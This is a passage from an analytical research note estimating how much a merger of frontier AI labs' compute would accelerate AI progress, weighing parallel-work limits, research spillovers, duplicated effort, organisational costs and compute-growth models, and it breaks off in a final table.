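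The amount of work that can run in parallel can grow. A good simulator would let a factory test many changes at the same time. Trammell's example in AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more compute at once. But each such improvement is itself a research problem and takes time.

He is mainly interested in what happens after AI automates research and the number of AI researchers starts to grow very quickly. There are three cases:

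- If capacity grows at least as fast as research input, the standard models are right and it has no effect.
- If it grows more slowly than research input but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
- If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

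A merger is a much smaller change than an explosion in the number of AI researchers. Trammell thinks a lack of raw input has usually held back technology more than a lack of capacity, which suggests that a lab could absorb some extra input. This is a reason to doubt that a lab with 2.5 times the compute would hit a hard limit.

But a merger happens suddenly. A lab that rents more chips over a year can adjust its tools and teams as it grows, while a project that got 4.5 times the compute within a month might have to use some of its chips for less useful work while it adjusted. AI agents could make this easier. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs, without years of training.

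### Tests with growing numbers of agents

Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how well research can run in parallel. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and measuring how much progress each group makes. Using one problem and one period would help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers could also see how many agents can work on the problem before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. He also suggests looking at past improvements to see which could have been discovered at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

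METR (2026) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. By April 2026, AI agents had been credited with four of the recent contributions. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that spent two weeks on a version of the contest where the goal was to reduce the number of training steps. In about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, they cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. We can't tell from this what more or fewer parallel runs would have achieved in the same two weeks.

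A few experiments vary the number of workers and measure the time saved. In SkyPilot's test, 16 GPUs took about 8 hours to reach a result that would have taken about 72 hours with experiments run one at a time, a ninefold speedup. SkyPilot simulated the slower case instead of running it.

*Agensh* (2026) used far more agents, but their task was to reproduce software, not do research. On one of the programs, 8 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check, and 128 agents by the 30-minute check, so sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast. After six hours, a single agent had passed 34% of the tests and 128 agents had passed 51%. Increasing the number of agents eightfold, to 1,024, raised this only to 55%.

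Zarov and colleagues tested a chief agent that can bring in up to eight specialist agents. The team reached similar average scores to a single agent on 12 benchmarks in about a third of the time, with both generating the same total amount of text. The researchers calculated these times from the agents' work instead of measuring them directly.

We can use Amdahl's formula to estimate the serial share in each experiment. The share grows with the size of the team, because adding workers shortens only the parallel part. In SkyPilot's test, serial steps take up about 5% of the time with one GPU, but 47% with sixteen. The last two columns show how much each team would gain if it became 2.5 or 4.5 times as large:

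| Experiment | Starting point | Serial share | m = 2.5 | m = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyPilot | 1 GPU | 0.05 | 2.3× | 3.8× |
| SkyPilot | 16 GPUs | 0.47 | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| Zarov and colleagues | 1 agent | 0.25 | 1.8× | 2.4× |
| Zarov and colleagues | 9 agents | 0.75 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| *Agensh* | 8 agents | 0.29 | 1.7× | 2.2× |
| *Agensh* | 128 agents | 0.87 | 1.1× | 1.1× |

A frontier lab is more like the larger teams, since it already runs many experiments and agents at once. But those teams' low figures probably understate a lab's gain, because each experiment gave more workers the same task, whereas a lab that grows also takes on more projects. The tasks are also very different from a lab's research, and SkyPilot's experiments last only five minutes each. I wouldn't rely on any particular row, but the table shows that a large gain from the first few workers is weak evidence about the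 gain from a merger.

Running many more experiments can also produce little extra progress. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs about eight times as many experiments on eight GPUs as on one. With eight GPUs, the system reached an average percentile rank of 81.5 in machine-learning competitions after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72 hours. Tripling the time, and with it the number of experiments, raised the average rank by only 1.6 points, though improvements are harder to make near the top of a ranking.

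The results closest to AI research are mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four parallel agents with a single agent on four tasks. The parallel agents did better on three, with a 21% higher score on one, but gained nothing on the fourth, autoresearch on nanochat, another small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, including nanochat training, and found that the effect of team size depends on the task. It recommends using only enough agents to keep the available experiment compute busy. If that is right, a merger that adds compute also raises the number of agents a project can usefully run.

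Some evidence suggests that better organisation raises the limit, as Trammell's model assumes. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents optimised GPU kernels, the small programs that do a chip's calculations. Kernels from agents that shared results and had specialised roles ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than kernels from agents working independently. Agents that shared results without the roles did worse in every comparison.

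Zarov and colleagues found that the performance of a team of agents also depends on training. They trained a model to work in teams, and nine copies working together beat a single copy on 12 of 16 benchmarks. When they put two other models into the same kind of team without that training, each did worse than it had alone on 12 of the 16. A merged project that started many more copies of an agent might therefore gain little until it had trained them to work together.

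## Duplicated work and the value of separate attempts

Rival labs often work on the same problems as the leading lab, and the leading lab picks up some of their discoveries. If the labs are secretly running the same experiments, a merger would help more, because a single owner could stop the repetition and use the chips for something new. But a merger would add less if good ideas soon reach every lab anyway, since the leader already gets much of the benefit of its rivals' compute.

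Suppose two equal labs can each solve ten problems a year. If both work on the same ten, each ends the year with ten solutions whether or not they share them, while a merged lab would have twenty. If they work on different problems and share everything, each ends the year with twenty, and merging adds nothing. The leading lab therefore benefits from other labs' research only when that research reaches it and it hasn't already done the same work.

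### A formula for spillover

Economists call it a spillover when one firm benefits from another's research. Let φ be the fraction of rivals' research that already benefits the leading lab. If we count the leader's own research as 1 unit and its rivals' as m − 1, the leader has the use of 1 + φ(m − 1) units before a merger and m units afterwards. Its useful research grows by a factor of

m / (1 + φ(m − 1))

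This is a simple illustration and doesn't come from the literature. There don't seem to be any measurements of φ for frontier labs.

| φ | m = 2.5 | m = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no spillover) | 2.5× | 4.5× |
| 0.25 | 1.8× | 2.4× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 0.75 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 1 (full spillover) | 1× | 1× |

When spillovers are strong, a larger merger adds little. With φ = 0.5, the leader already gets half of whatever its rivals produce, so merging with them less than doubles its useful research, however many join.

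These factors measure research effort, and speed would probably rise by less. With a parallelization penalty of λ = 0.6, the gains for φ = 0.5 fall to about 1.2 and 1.3. These figures may be too low, because some estimates of λ come from data on many competing organisations and so already reflect the work those organisations duplicate.

The formula probably overstates spillover for the larger merger. The five labs' compute at the end of 2025 gives a multiple of only 3.5, so the rest of the 4.5 would have to come from chips that were running recommendation systems and other workloads, from which the leader learns little about AI research. If φ = 0.5 applies only to the rival labs' part of the pool, the gain is 2.0 instead of 1.6.

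Spillovers also take time. Suppose the leader learns everything its rivals discover, but four months late. Merging would give it the last four months of their work at once, which is worth 2.4 months of progress for m = 2.5 and 3.1 months for m = 4.5. After that, its research would go no faster than it did before the merger, because its rivals' discoveries were already arriving at a steady rate.

### How quickly the labs match each other

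The leading American labs are close in capability. In early 2026, leaderboard positions changed hands within weeks or even days, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab.

But we can infer little about φ from a close race, because labs can be level either by copying each other or by making the same discoveries separately. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) explain that independent teams often make similar discoveries because much of the knowledge is public, including the open problems and many of the possible ways to attack them. They add that double discoveries somewhat understate how much work teams duplicate, because historians rarely record the teams that tried the same problem and failed.

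Rivals can sometimes match a method within months. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but didn't publish the training method. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released reasoning models. They may have been working on similar methods already, but they learned from o1 that the approach worked.

Knowing that something is possible can be a large part of the spillover. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimates that, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible. A lab that wants to sell its best model can't easily keep this knowledge secret.

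Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can move between labs freely, and the labs pay a great deal to attract them. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* mentions that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years. It also describes "reverse-acquihires", in which a large company hires a start-up's best staff without buying the start-up.

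Hiring doesn't transfer everything, though. jhallard points out that Meta had recruited top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI but still hadn't regained a place alongside the leading labs, and argues that a top team depends on a particular combination of researchers, leadership, resources and mission, not just talent.

Labs keep many of the details secret, such as their training data, their synthetic data pipelines, and their refinements to the rules that predict how a model will improve with scale. A merger would let the project see all of this. But jhallard warns that some improvements depend on a particular model design and would be hard to add to another lab's system. A lab may not know how to use a rival's training code the way it knows how to use a new GPU, so the knowledge that rivals can't copy today may also be the hardest for a merged project to use.

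Measuring φ would be difficult even with full access to the labs' records. *GitSwarm* (2026) describes AI research agents that store their experiments in a shared repository, where later agents can build on them. The agents' results improved, but the paper cautions that this doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from earlier agents' discoveries. To find out, researchers would have to trace which experiments influenced which decisions.

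The evidence suggests φ is high for broad ideas and lower for the details of making them work. It is unlikely to be near 0, given how quickly the labs matched o1, or near 1, given Meta's difficulties.

### Why it can pay to try several approaches

Some repeated effort is useful because, when nobody knows which approach will work, several teams trying different ones are more likely to solve a problem soon. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) modelled this for the US Air Force and concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, the best option is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. They belong mainly in the early stages of development, before the expensive work begins.

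AI research often fits this description. A small experiment costs far less than a final training run, and researchers often can't predict which ideas will still help at larger scale. By Nelson's reasoning, a merged project should let many teams try different ideas in small experiments and combine the best ones in a few large runs. Pooling would save the most on the large runs, because rival labs each pay for their own trial runs and final run to produce models of similar ability.

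Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considers a problem with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success, and shows that some schedules can shorten the expected time to a solution. A simple version shows how this might apply to a merger. Suppose each attempt takes a month and succeeds or fails independently of the others. The leading lab can afford ten attempts at once, so a project with m = 2.5 can afford 25 and one with m = 4.5 can afford 45. The expected time to the first success is then:

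| Chance that each attempt works | 10 at once | 25 at once | 45 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 1.0 month |
| 1% | 10.5 months | 4.5 months | 2.7 months |

If each attempt has a 10% chance, the larger merger finds a solution only 1.5 times as fast, because ten attempts usually include a success. If each has a 1% chance, it finds one 3.8 times as fast. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) likewise finds that it is worth supporting more approaches when each is less likely to succeed and when the benefits are larger. A merger would therefore help most with important problems where any one approach is unlikely to work.

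The example assumes that the extra attempts take different approaches. If 25 teams all try variations on one idea and the idea is wrong, they will probably all fail. The example also assumes that the leader learns nothing from its rivals' attempts. If rivals are already trying other approaches and the successful one soon becomes known, the leader gets much of this benefit without merging.

Sharing results doesn't by itself prevent duplication. *AgentRxiv* (2025) had simulated labs of AI agents write research papers and share them with each other. One lab working alone wrote 40 papers in 50.6 hours for $92. Three labs working at the same time wrote 40 each in 42 to 64 hours, for about $280 in total. They reached given levels of accuracy sooner than the single lab, but they repeated some work and made less progress for the money. Labs working at the same time can't learn from papers the others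 haven't finished, so a merged project would need someone to divide up the work in advance.

### Whether one owner would choose a better mix

Competition can push rivals towards projects that are too similar. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two firms each choose a research project. Society benefits only from the better result, and the firm that produces it takes the whole reward. Unusual projects cost more, but they are less likely to fail for the same reasons as the other firm's project.

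Suppose each of two labs has a 40% chance of making some discovery. If they use the same approach and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 40%. If one switches to a completely independent approach with the same odds, that chance rises to 64%. A single owner of both labs would pay up to 24% of the discovery's value for the switch.

A lab competing for the reward would pay only half as much as a merged project to try the unusual approach. Assuming the two labs are equally likely to take the reward when both succeed, a lab has a 20% chance of getting it if they use the same approach and a 32% chance if it switches to the unusual one. The other half of the benefit goes to its rival, which also faces less direct competition. If the unusual approach costs an extra 12% to 24% of the discovery's value, a merged project would try it, but neither rival would.

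Research on patent races has found this bias towards similar projects, according to *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* (Bulut and Moschini, 2005). The bias depends on unusual projects being more expensive. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) finds that neither firms nor society prefers similar projects for their own sake. In the example, a lab would switch if both approaches cost the same, because switching would raise its chance of getting the reward by 12 percentage points.

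AI labs also don't seem to compete for a single prize. Several of them earn large revenues at the same time, and a lab that loses first place on a leaderboard may regain it within weeks. This argument for a merger applies less when a lab's revenue depends less on being first.

A single owner does not do better in every model. In *The road not taken*, an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects that firms develop, whereas more intense competition reduces duplication and increases variety. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing firms may do too much of it. Whether a merger improves the mix of projects therefore depends on how much of the duplication it removes was wasteful.

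These models all concern incentives, but a single owner can also be wrong about which ideas are good. Suppose a good but unpopular idea has a 20% chance of winning over the managers of any one lab. If five labs decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will try it, compared with 20% if a single committee decides for everyone. The real gap would be smaller, because researchers at rival labs read the same papers and often share opinions.

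In the 1960s, many American particle physicists favoured an approach called the bootstrap model. Some Soviet physicists, working in relative isolation, kept developing gauge field theories, which later became the basis of the standard model of particle physics. A single research programme run by the American majority might well have dropped gauge theories.

Frontier labs have made different bets too. jhallard mentions OpenAI's early investment in reasoning and the choice between dense models, which use all their parameters on every input, and sparse ones, which use only some. Such choices affect a lab's hardware and expertise for years. If one lab's bet succeeds, the others can try to copy it, so the whole field can benefit from the variety.

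AI agents could make the loss of variety worse. Trammell writes that copies of one model have highly correlated biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. If a merged project ran all its research on the leading lab's model, it could have many more agents but less variety among them. It could instead use all the labs' models together, which rivals have little reason to let each other do today.

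A single owner is probably better at choosing approaches when people broadly agree on the options and the main problem is that everyone picks the cheapest, while separate labs are better when people disagree about which ideas could work at all. A project could try to get both benefits by giving several teams their own compute and the right to ignore instructions from headquarters, but a director under pressure to save chips might soon start overruling them.

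### What a single project might lose

Forethought lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the reasons a single Western project might be slower than its compute suggests. It calls its analysis a rough research note and doesn't estimate the size of either effect. Its best guess is that centralising would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power, so this isn't a forecast of slower research.

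A moderate loss of productivity in the merged organisation could cancel the gain from pooling. If φ = 0.5, pooling increases useful research 1.4-fold when m = 2.5 and 1.6-fold when m = 4.5. A 30% loss of productivity would cancel the smaller gain, and a 39% loss would cancel the larger one. Without spillovers, the losses would have to be 60% and 78%, respectively, to cancel the gains.

A reader of the note argued that the speedup might not happen at all, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, how to debug training runs and which research to prioritise. A badly run organisation with ten times the budget might therefore achieve less than a well-run one. The reader thought a single project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competing companies, and expected full consolidation to slow AI down. Someone replying on Forethought's behalf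 tentatively agreed, but said a large enough increase in compute might change the answer.

If differences in management make labs' research speeds vary with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the best-run of five labs would typically be about 23% faster than average. A merged project with average management would lose that advantage, reducing a speedup of 1.4 to about 1.2.

A government could reduce this loss by putting the best-run lab in charge, as OpenBrain stays in charge in AI 2027. But the lab with the most compute isn't necessarily the best run, and without competitors it would be hard to tell whether its managers were still doing well. jhallard expects a government to judge labs by benchmark positions and compliance, because it can't easily see how quickly they turn research into better models.

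Forethought points out that teams within a single project might still race one another. It also describes a more limited form of centralisation, in which the project does only the initial training and safety testing, while several companies adapt the resulting models and sell access to them. This would keep some competition, though mostly in products and later stages of training.

Large companies can narrow the range of research even without a merger. TechCentral.ie reports that commercial goals limit what researchers at the big labs can explore, and that start-ups offer more room for work outside large language models. A national project with no customers might give its researchers more freedom than they have now, but it might also replace commercial goals with military ones.

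The pharmaceutical industry's long series of mergers doesn't settle the question. Comanor and Scherer (2012), in *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, note that drug research became less productive while the large companies became more concentrated, but they say this isn't enough to show that one caused the other. Some companies merged because their research was going badly, so the decline may have caused some of the mergers.

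### The time and staff a merger costs

Physical equipment may be the easiest part to move. jhallard thinks a lab could start using another company's existing data centres within weeks, provided it can run them. That is optimistic compared with AI 2027, where the Chinese merger takes months, and an American project would also have to combine different kinds of chips.

People may take longer to adjust. Much of jhallard's essay is a thought experiment in which the government puts growing pressure on one unwilling lab. Employees stop working late, communicate more formally and spend more time on documents that protect them from blame. A new version of the lab's model takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important people leave within a month, and their replacements have to learn fragile systems that few others understand.

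These details are invented, and a merger that the labs supported, like the American one in AI 2027, might go much better. Even then, some teams would find that another lab had already done the same work.

A slow start can cancel out several months of the gain from merging. If research runs at half speed for the first three months, the merged project falls a month and a half behind an unmerged lab. If it then runs at 1.4 times the old speed, it catches up about six and three-quarter months after the merger. At 1.6 times, it catches up after about five and a half months.

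Security rules could also exclude some researchers. Frontier labs employ many people on visas or with dual citizenship, and jhallard notes that classified work brings clearance requirements, which divide the staff and make communication harder. Suppose a project has 2.5 times the leading lab's compute but gains no researchers and loses a fifth of that lab's staff. With equal weights on compute and labour and σ = 1, research effort grows 1.4-fold, compared with 1.6-fold if no researchers are lost.

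Losing a few people can affect many others. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Big Tech Inventor Mobility Leads to Higher Productivity* describes a study of inventors who moved between large technology companies. They had often connected other inventors to each other, and after they left, their former colleagues worked together less.

Some of those who leave would start companies, as senior employees did when they left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic. Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025) used patent data to study firms founded by inventors who had left innovative companies. These firms did better than other new firms throughout their existence, but their creation temporarily reduced innovation at the companies the inventors had left.

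It isn't clear whether research would go faster if people couldn't leave. Trammell says that AI models presumably won't be tempted to quit and start competitors, and that some growth models he discusses in an earlier paper suggest this would help technology enormously. One plausible reason is that a lab gains more from research, and can share it more freely internally, if it doesn't expect its staff to take the results elsewhere. But Baslandze and Vardishvili's results suggest that such departures are an important source of productivity growth for the economy as a whole. A merged project that stopped its researchers from leaving might go faster itself but prevent them from founding new companies like Anthropic.

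A government that takes over the labs should lose fewer essential staff as AI agents do more of the research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to take over against their will, and jhallard thinks a lab run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much easier. Nobody knows how soon labs will reach that point, or whether a few dozen people will remain essential. Waiting would reduce the government's risk of losing people it needs, but it would leave the project less time to benefit from the pooled compute.

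## From more compute to earlier dates

How many months a merger saves depends on how much work is left when the labs merge and how fast the merged project can do it. That pace depends only partly on research speed, because training with more chips also raises effective compute.

Suppose again that the leading lab needs 12 months to raise its effective compute eightfold through better software alone. If a merger with m = 2.5 makes research 1.4 times as fast and changes nothing else, the same gain takes 8.6 months. If the merged project also trains with 2.5 times as much compute, its software has to improve only 3.2-fold, which takes 4.8 months.

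The last figure is too optimistic because it is calculated as if the project had a larger model on the day of the merger. The project would still have to train that model, and how long that takes depends on how much compute the project can use each month.

### Training compute as a flow

Davidson's model, GATE and the standard AI Futures Model all multiply a lab's accumulated training compute by its current software efficiency. Suppose a lab has used 100 units of training compute and then doubles its software efficiency. In these models, its effective compute immediately rises from 100 to 200, as if the efficiency gain also applied to training that finished years ago.

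It is more realistic to treat training compute as a flow, so that a better method raises the value only of compute spent from then on. Effective compute then grows each year by

T × S

where T is the training compute the lab uses per year and S is its software efficiency. In the example, the lab has to spend another 50 units with the new method to get from 100 to 200. At 100 units a year, this takes six months. With a tenth of the compute it takes five years, and with 2.5 times the compute about ten weeks.

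The distinction matters most when compute changes suddenly. In the multiplicative models, a modeller studying a tenfold cut in compute has to decide how it changes the accumulated total. Dividing the total by ten exaggerates the slowdown, because a lab that loses chips keeps the models it has already trained. Leaving the total alone and letting it grow more slowly understates the slowdown, because each new method still upgrades all the earlier training without using more compute.

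The same two shortcuts would distort an estimate of a merger's effect. Multiplying accumulated compute by 2.5 implies that the project gets a much better model overnight, while leaving the total unchanged omits much of the benefit of training faster.

### The effect of a tenfold cut

With training treated as a flow, the AI Futures Model estimates that a company that loses nine tenths of its R&D compute would progress about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The company cuts experiments, AI research agents and final training runs by the same fraction. The estimate compares how long it takes to get from one capability milestone to a later one in two cases. In the first, compute and labour stay frozen at their levels at the first milestone. In the second, compute falls tenfold at that milestone and stays there.

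At first, progress slows by the full factor of ten. The rate of progress is the growth rate of effective compute, or

T × S / E

where E is the effective compute accumulated so far. On the day of the cut, T falls to a tenth while S and E stay the same.

The rate of progress then partly recovers. Software keeps improving, and its growth slows by less than a factor of ten because research has diminishing returns to compute. For a while T × S grows faster than E, so the rate rises until effective compute and software grow at the same rate.

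We can calculate the lasting slowdown, N, from three quantities: the cut, k; the factor, f, by which the cut slows software progress at a given level of software; and the rising difficulty of ideas, β.

1. Compare the two cases at the same capability, so that E is the same in both, after the rates have settled.
2. The lab with less compute trains at T / k and makes progress N times more slowly. For T × S / E to give that rate, it must have k / N times as much software efficiency as the other lab.
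3. Its software improves f times more slowly because it has less compute for research. It has also used up more of the easier ideas, which slows it by a further factor of (k / N)^β.
4. Since effective compute now grows only as fast as software, N = f × (k / N)^β.

Solving for N gives

N = (f × k^β)^(1 / (1 + β))

For example, the AI Futures Model gives experiment compute an exponent of 0.65, so cutting that compute tenfold makes software progress about 4.5 times slower once coding labour is abundant. With that value of f, a β of about 0.6 gives N = 6. To reach each level of capability, the lab then needs 1.7 times the software efficiency it would have needed with all its chips.

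If β is close to zero, N is close to f. Further software improvements are then no harder than earlier ones, so the lab can make up for missing training compute with better software and loses only research speed. If β is very large, N approaches k. Better software is then so hard to find that it can't replace the missing compute, and progress slows by the full factor of ten.

N doesn't depend much on when the cut happens. With the other settings at their medians, it ranges from 5.2 to about 6 across capability levels. If the cut comes two years before AI can do all of a lab's coding, the median slowdown falls to about 5, probably because human researchers do more of the work then and the cut doesn't affect them.

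Most of the uncertainty about N comes from the current rate of software progress. If software is improving quickly relative to the growth in research effort, β must be low, and N is closer to f. Estimates of that rate vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. The next most important input is how strongly software progress depends on experiment compute, and the estimate of that comes from the poll of AI researchers.

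The calculation also treats all AI development as a single training run that never ends, but labs sometimes have to start from scratch, for example when they adopt a new model design. Restarting takes much longer for a lab with few chips, so a real tenfold cut in compute would probably slow progress somewhat more than calculated.

### Reversing the calculation for a merger

No published run of this model seems to cover a merger, so the figures here are inferred from its results for a cut in compute. In the model, a tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, which means the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.78. If the same exponent holds for increases, a merger with m = 2.5 makes progress about 2.0 times as fast, and one with m = 4.5 makes it about 3.2 times as fast.

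| Slowdown from a tenfold cut | Exponent | m = 2.5 | m = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× (low end of the 80% interval) | 0.54 | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| 5× (median, two years before automated coding) | 0.70 | 1.9× | 2.9× |
| 6× (median) | 0.78 | 2.0× | 3.2× |
| 8× (high end) | 0.90 | 2.3× | 3.9× |

Many of these speedups are larger than the estimates for research alone, because they also count faster training. The formula shows how much difference this makes for values of λ and β from other models:

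| λ and β | m = 2.5, research alone | m = 2.5, overall progress | m = 4.5, research alone | m = 4.5, overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.32, staff and compute grow | 1.4× | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.3× |
| 0.7 and 0.56, staff and compute grow | 1.9× | 2.1× | 2.9× | 3.4× |
| 0.6 and 0.5, only compute grows | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.6× | 2.2× |

The last row uses Forethought's λ, puts half the weight on compute, and adjusts Forethought's β to the scale of training efficiency. For a tenfold change in compute, the three rows give factors of 3.5, 6.4 and 3.4. The AI Futures median is therefore close to what λ = 0.7 implies, and the low end of the interval is more appropriate for λ = 0.4.

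After a merger, progress first becomes 2.5 times as fast, because the project trains with 2.5 times the compute, and then settles at about twice the old speed. This adjustment would be much quicker than the recovery from a cut. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year beforehand, and leaving rising difficulty aside, half of the adjustment takes less than two months after the merger but around two years after a tenfold cut. The lower, lasting speedup is therefore the better one to use for a merger.

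Even the lasting figure may be too high. Multiplying a lab's compute probably speeds up its research by a smaller factor than dividing its compute by the same number would slow it down, especially if its staff doesn't grow. With equal weights on compute and labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cutting a lab's compute to a tenth makes its research 5.5 times slower, but giving it ten times as much compute makes its research only 1.8 times as fast. With the AI Futures Model's elasticity of about 0.87, the factors are 3.5 and 2.9. The asymmetry is smaller when compute changes by a factor of 2.5, and smaller again if AI agents supply most of the labour.

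The reversal also leaves out what the leading lab already learns from its rivals. A lab that loses its own chips can still copy other labs, but a merged project already includes the labs the leader used to copy.

Treating training as one continuous run slightly understates what a merger would add, because extra compute makes it quicker to restart training from scratch. This seems unlikely to outweigh the other problems, which overstate the gain, because the leading lab already has enough compute to restart when it needs to.

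### One large increase or continued growth

The reversal compares a project with compute fixed at m to a lab with compute fixed at 1. Real labs keep adding compute, which makes the gain from a merger look quite different.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker study METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while the compute used for AI research and training grew at a steady rate.

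In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and its growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's. When the model also includes human researchers and their number keeps growing, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

A merger raises the level of compute but not its growth rate. In this model, software would improve faster for a while, then run into harder problems and return to its old pace at a higher level. Every later milestone would arrive earlier by the same amount, ln m / ln g, as in the fixed-months argument. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is about 8 months for m = 2.5 and 13 months for m = 4.5. The values of λ and β don't affect this result, because they change the effects of a merger and of ordinary compute growth by the same factor.

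This model and the reversed one give different time savings. If compute is fixed, the merged project keeps an advantage of m over the lab it replaced, and the time it saves grows with the amount of work remaining. But if compute keeps growing, the time saved levels off at a fixed number of months.

The growing-compute model probably fits the years before AI does most of the research, since it rules out a software intelligence explosion. The reversed model fits better if AI does most of the research and the remaining progress takes only a year or so, because the stock of chips would change much less than the software in that time.

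Part of the gain in the growing-compute model comes simply from training models with more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the models differ mainly in training compute. Their estimate implies that 2.5 times the training compute makes the time horizon about 1.5 times as long, and 4.5 times the compute makes it twice as long. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, these increases are equal to about 4 and 7 months of progress. The rest has to come from faster research.

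The evidence for that estimate is limited. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the data fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained the large and small Llama models on the same amount of text, which isn't the best use of compute for the large ones. Correcting for this improves the fit, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker still don't consider two families of models decisive.

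### What happens if growth slows

Over several years, the growth rate of compute can matter more than a merger. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, this slowdown delays AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

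The delays would be longer if returns to training compute are falling, as the largest Llama and Qwen models may suggest. In a version of the model that allows for this, week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two. A merger saves more time when compute grows slowly, but even with compute doubling each year, the larger merger would save only a little over two years.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives practical reasons to expect a slowdown. It argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once and would rather fund tenfold steps, checking the results after each one. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects take longer to plan and build.

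The AI Futures Model estimates how much a complete stop in compute growth would delay AI progress. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, AI that can do all of a lab's coding arrives in 2030, and superintelligence follows 16 months later. If experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, automated coding arrives in 2039, so progress towards it is about four times slower. Superintelligence then takes well over five more years.

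The slowdown in this case comes from both research and training. The model assumes that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. At current growth rates of compute and staff, compute then accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. Without growth in compute, software progress gradually slows to about 30% of its normal pace, and averages about half the normal pace over the first 12 years. If software and growth in training compute each account for about half of AI progress, halving software progress and losing the growth in training compute leaves about a quarter of the original speed.

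A later halt delays progress less, because the lab has more chips by then and keeps them. If growth stops at the start of 2029, automated coding arrives in March 2031, 2.2 years later instead of 1.2. The period from automated coding to superintelligence still lengthens to about four years.

These dates have since changed. In August 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gave its members' median estimates for automated coding as 2027 to 2030. The group later reported that its timelines had shortened slightly. With less time before the milestone, a halt in growth or a merger would move its date by fewer months.

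A merger could eventually leave a project with less compute than the leading lab would have had alone, if it slowed the construction of new data centres. Suppose the leading lab would have tripled its compute every year, but the merged project only doubles its own. The unmerged lab would have overtaken a project with m = 2.5 after 27 months, and one with m = 4.5 after a little under four years.

### A merger on a calendar

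Suppose the leading lab needs 24 more months to reach some capability with compute held fixed. The median estimate from the reversed calculation is that a merger with m = 2.5 makes progress 2.04 times as fast. The remaining work then takes just under 12 months, so the merger saves about 12 months.

Now suppose that all work stops for the first four months while the labs combine. It reaches the capability after just under 16 months, and the saving falls to 8. In general,

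months saved = D × (1 − 1/v) − d

where D is the number of months of work left, v is the speedup and d is the length of the standstill. The saving is zero when D = d / (1 − 1/v). With a speedup of 2.04 and a four-month standstill, this is just under 8 months. If the leading lab had less work left than that, merging would delay the capability.

| Speedup | Saved out of 24 months, no standstill | Saved with a four-month standstill | Work left at which the merger saves nothing |
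|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 7 months | 3 months | 14 months |
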